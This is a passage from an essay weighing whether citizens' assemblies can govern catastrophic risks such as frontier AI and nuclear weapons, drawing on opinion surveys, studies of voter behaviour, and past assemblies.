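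Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a worldwide assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most powerful AI should advance. A 2026 report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for Britain. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) accepts the general case for deliberation but argues that it leaves open which AI questions suit an assembly. Citizens are well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for new medicines, but they can't easily judge whether a particular test would detect a dangerous model, except by deciding which experts to trust.

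Surveys suggest that an assembly would be cautious. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed. In a Future of Life Institute poll published that October, 64 per cent of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and most respondents had probably thought little about the subject, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general preference for caution.

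### Whether the public is cautious

Cremer and Kemp cite surveys in which most people oppose using nuclear weapons. In one, by the Red Cross, 84 per cent of 16,000 young adults in 16 countries said that using nuclear weapons is never acceptable.

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino got a very different answer in 2017 by describing a particular war. They asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that the United States had invaded in response. The president could continue the ground war, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad. About 56 per cent preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent preferred it if it would kill two million. Even with two million deaths, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president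 ordered the strike.

The experiment offered only two courses of action, and respondents had minutes to choose between them. After several days with historians, lawyers and survivors of Hiroshima, they might have chosen differently, or asked why nobody was negotiating. But the result shows a weakness in Cremer and Kemp's argument. They expect voters to reject catastrophic measures largely out of self-interest, but self-interest gives Americans little reason to protect people in Mashhad. Members of a national assembly would also have little self-interested reason to protect foreigners, though this would be much less of a problem in a global assembly.

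Caution about one risk can also increase another. Cremer and Kemp cite the view that citizens are far too afraid of nuclear power as a sign that the public doesn't ignore danger. But Germany, whose voters had worried about reactor accidents for decades, closed its last reactors in 2023 while it was still burning coal. One result was more carbon dioxide.

### Famine, war and prevention

Democratic governments seem to prevent some disasters. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. A famine in Bengal killed perhaps three million people in 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. Cremer and Kemp add that democracy makes war less likely, though the evidence is strongest for wars between two democracies. Democracies have often fought other kinds of states, and an American president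 attacked Iran in 2026 without Congress's approval.

Cremer and Kemp concede that democracies have not ended malnutrition, and Sen's explanation for the absence of famines in democracies helps explain why. A famine is sudden and visible, so newspapers report it and voters punish the government. Chronic hunger kills less visibly, and India still has a great deal of it. Voters have even less to react to before a rare catastrophe, since they may see nothing until it happens.

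The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world, says politicians can win credit for responding to a crisis but hardly ever for preventing one. Voters would have to imagine the disaster that didn't happen to reward prevention, and they rarely do. Drezner adds that few organised groups lobby on catastrophic risks, so the rich people who pay attention to them have unusual influence.

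A 2009 study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters, county by county. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

These findings count against relying on elections but are a good argument for assemblies, whose members don't face re-election and can spend a whole day on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Their recommendations still need the support of politicians who do face re-election, and the second stage of Cremer and Kemp's proposal would return the recommendations to the wider public. Public approval is therefore a better safeguard against reckless action than against neglect.

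### Agendas, secrets and deadlines

Whoever writes an assembly's question has power over its agenda. The members of the 2021 Global Assembly had to say how humanity could address "the climate and ecological crisis" in a fair and effective way. This wording assumed that climate change was a crisis, but according to UNA-UK, 32 per cent of the members did not think it was. The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* explains that a committee of expert advisers chose the question. In Ireland and France, politicians chose the topics.

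One way around the problem is to let citizens choose which subjects new assemblies will discuss. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from former assembly members, has done this since 2019. Nobody has tried this with a subject as sensitive as nuclear weapons.

Secrecy would not prevent a citizens' assembly from deciding some questions about catastrophic risk. Its members could decide whether one person should be able to order a nuclear first strike without seeing a target list, and they could set licensing rules for dangerous pathogens without learning how to make one. Their task would be harder if officials claimed that secret evidence justified an exception to these rules. The assembly could ask for a few members with security clearance to check the claim, but the government grants the clearance, so it would be choosing who checks its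 own claim.

Assemblies are also too slow for some decisions. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot wait 68 hours for an assembly. Assemblies would have to recommend in advance who may use emergency powers and when those powers expire, and review what officials did afterwards. AI companies release new models every few weeks, and a standing assembly could respond faster than one recruited from scratch. But companies would know whom to lobby, so its members would need to change often.

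### Rival states

A national assembly can at most bind its own government. If an American assembly voted to stop the training of more powerful AI, Chinese companies could carry on, and opponents would say that the vote had given China the lead. The assembly could instead recommend that the United States offer to stop once inspectors confirmed that China had stopped. This would make American voters more likely to support a treaty, but the two governments would still have to negotiate it.

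Landemore's worldwide assembly would represent people on both sides, but it could not enforce its decisions. The organisers of the 2021 assembly kept governments at a distance so that powerful interests could not take it over. They didn't seek formal endorsement from the UN's climate body, and chose not to steer members towards discussing coal and other fossil fuels, although they expected these to be important at the summit. Conway-Lamb and colleagues conclude that this independence made the recommendations easy to ignore. They want future assemblies to have links with several institutions, whose officials would respond to proposals and explain what would help them, so that members could revise their ideas.

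Governments have begun to experiment with such links. As president of the 2025 UN climate summit, Brazil launched a "Citizens' Track" that includes a permanent citizens' assembly, as the Global Commons Alliance reports. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* is a campaign for something similar in international AI talks. Neither would bind governments. An elected government that ignored a well-known assembly might lose votes. A dictatorship would risk much less, and its citizens might be afraid to recommend anything their rulers opposed. A global assembly would therefore put more pressure on democracies than on their rivals, which is another reason to make its demands conditional on restraint by all sides.
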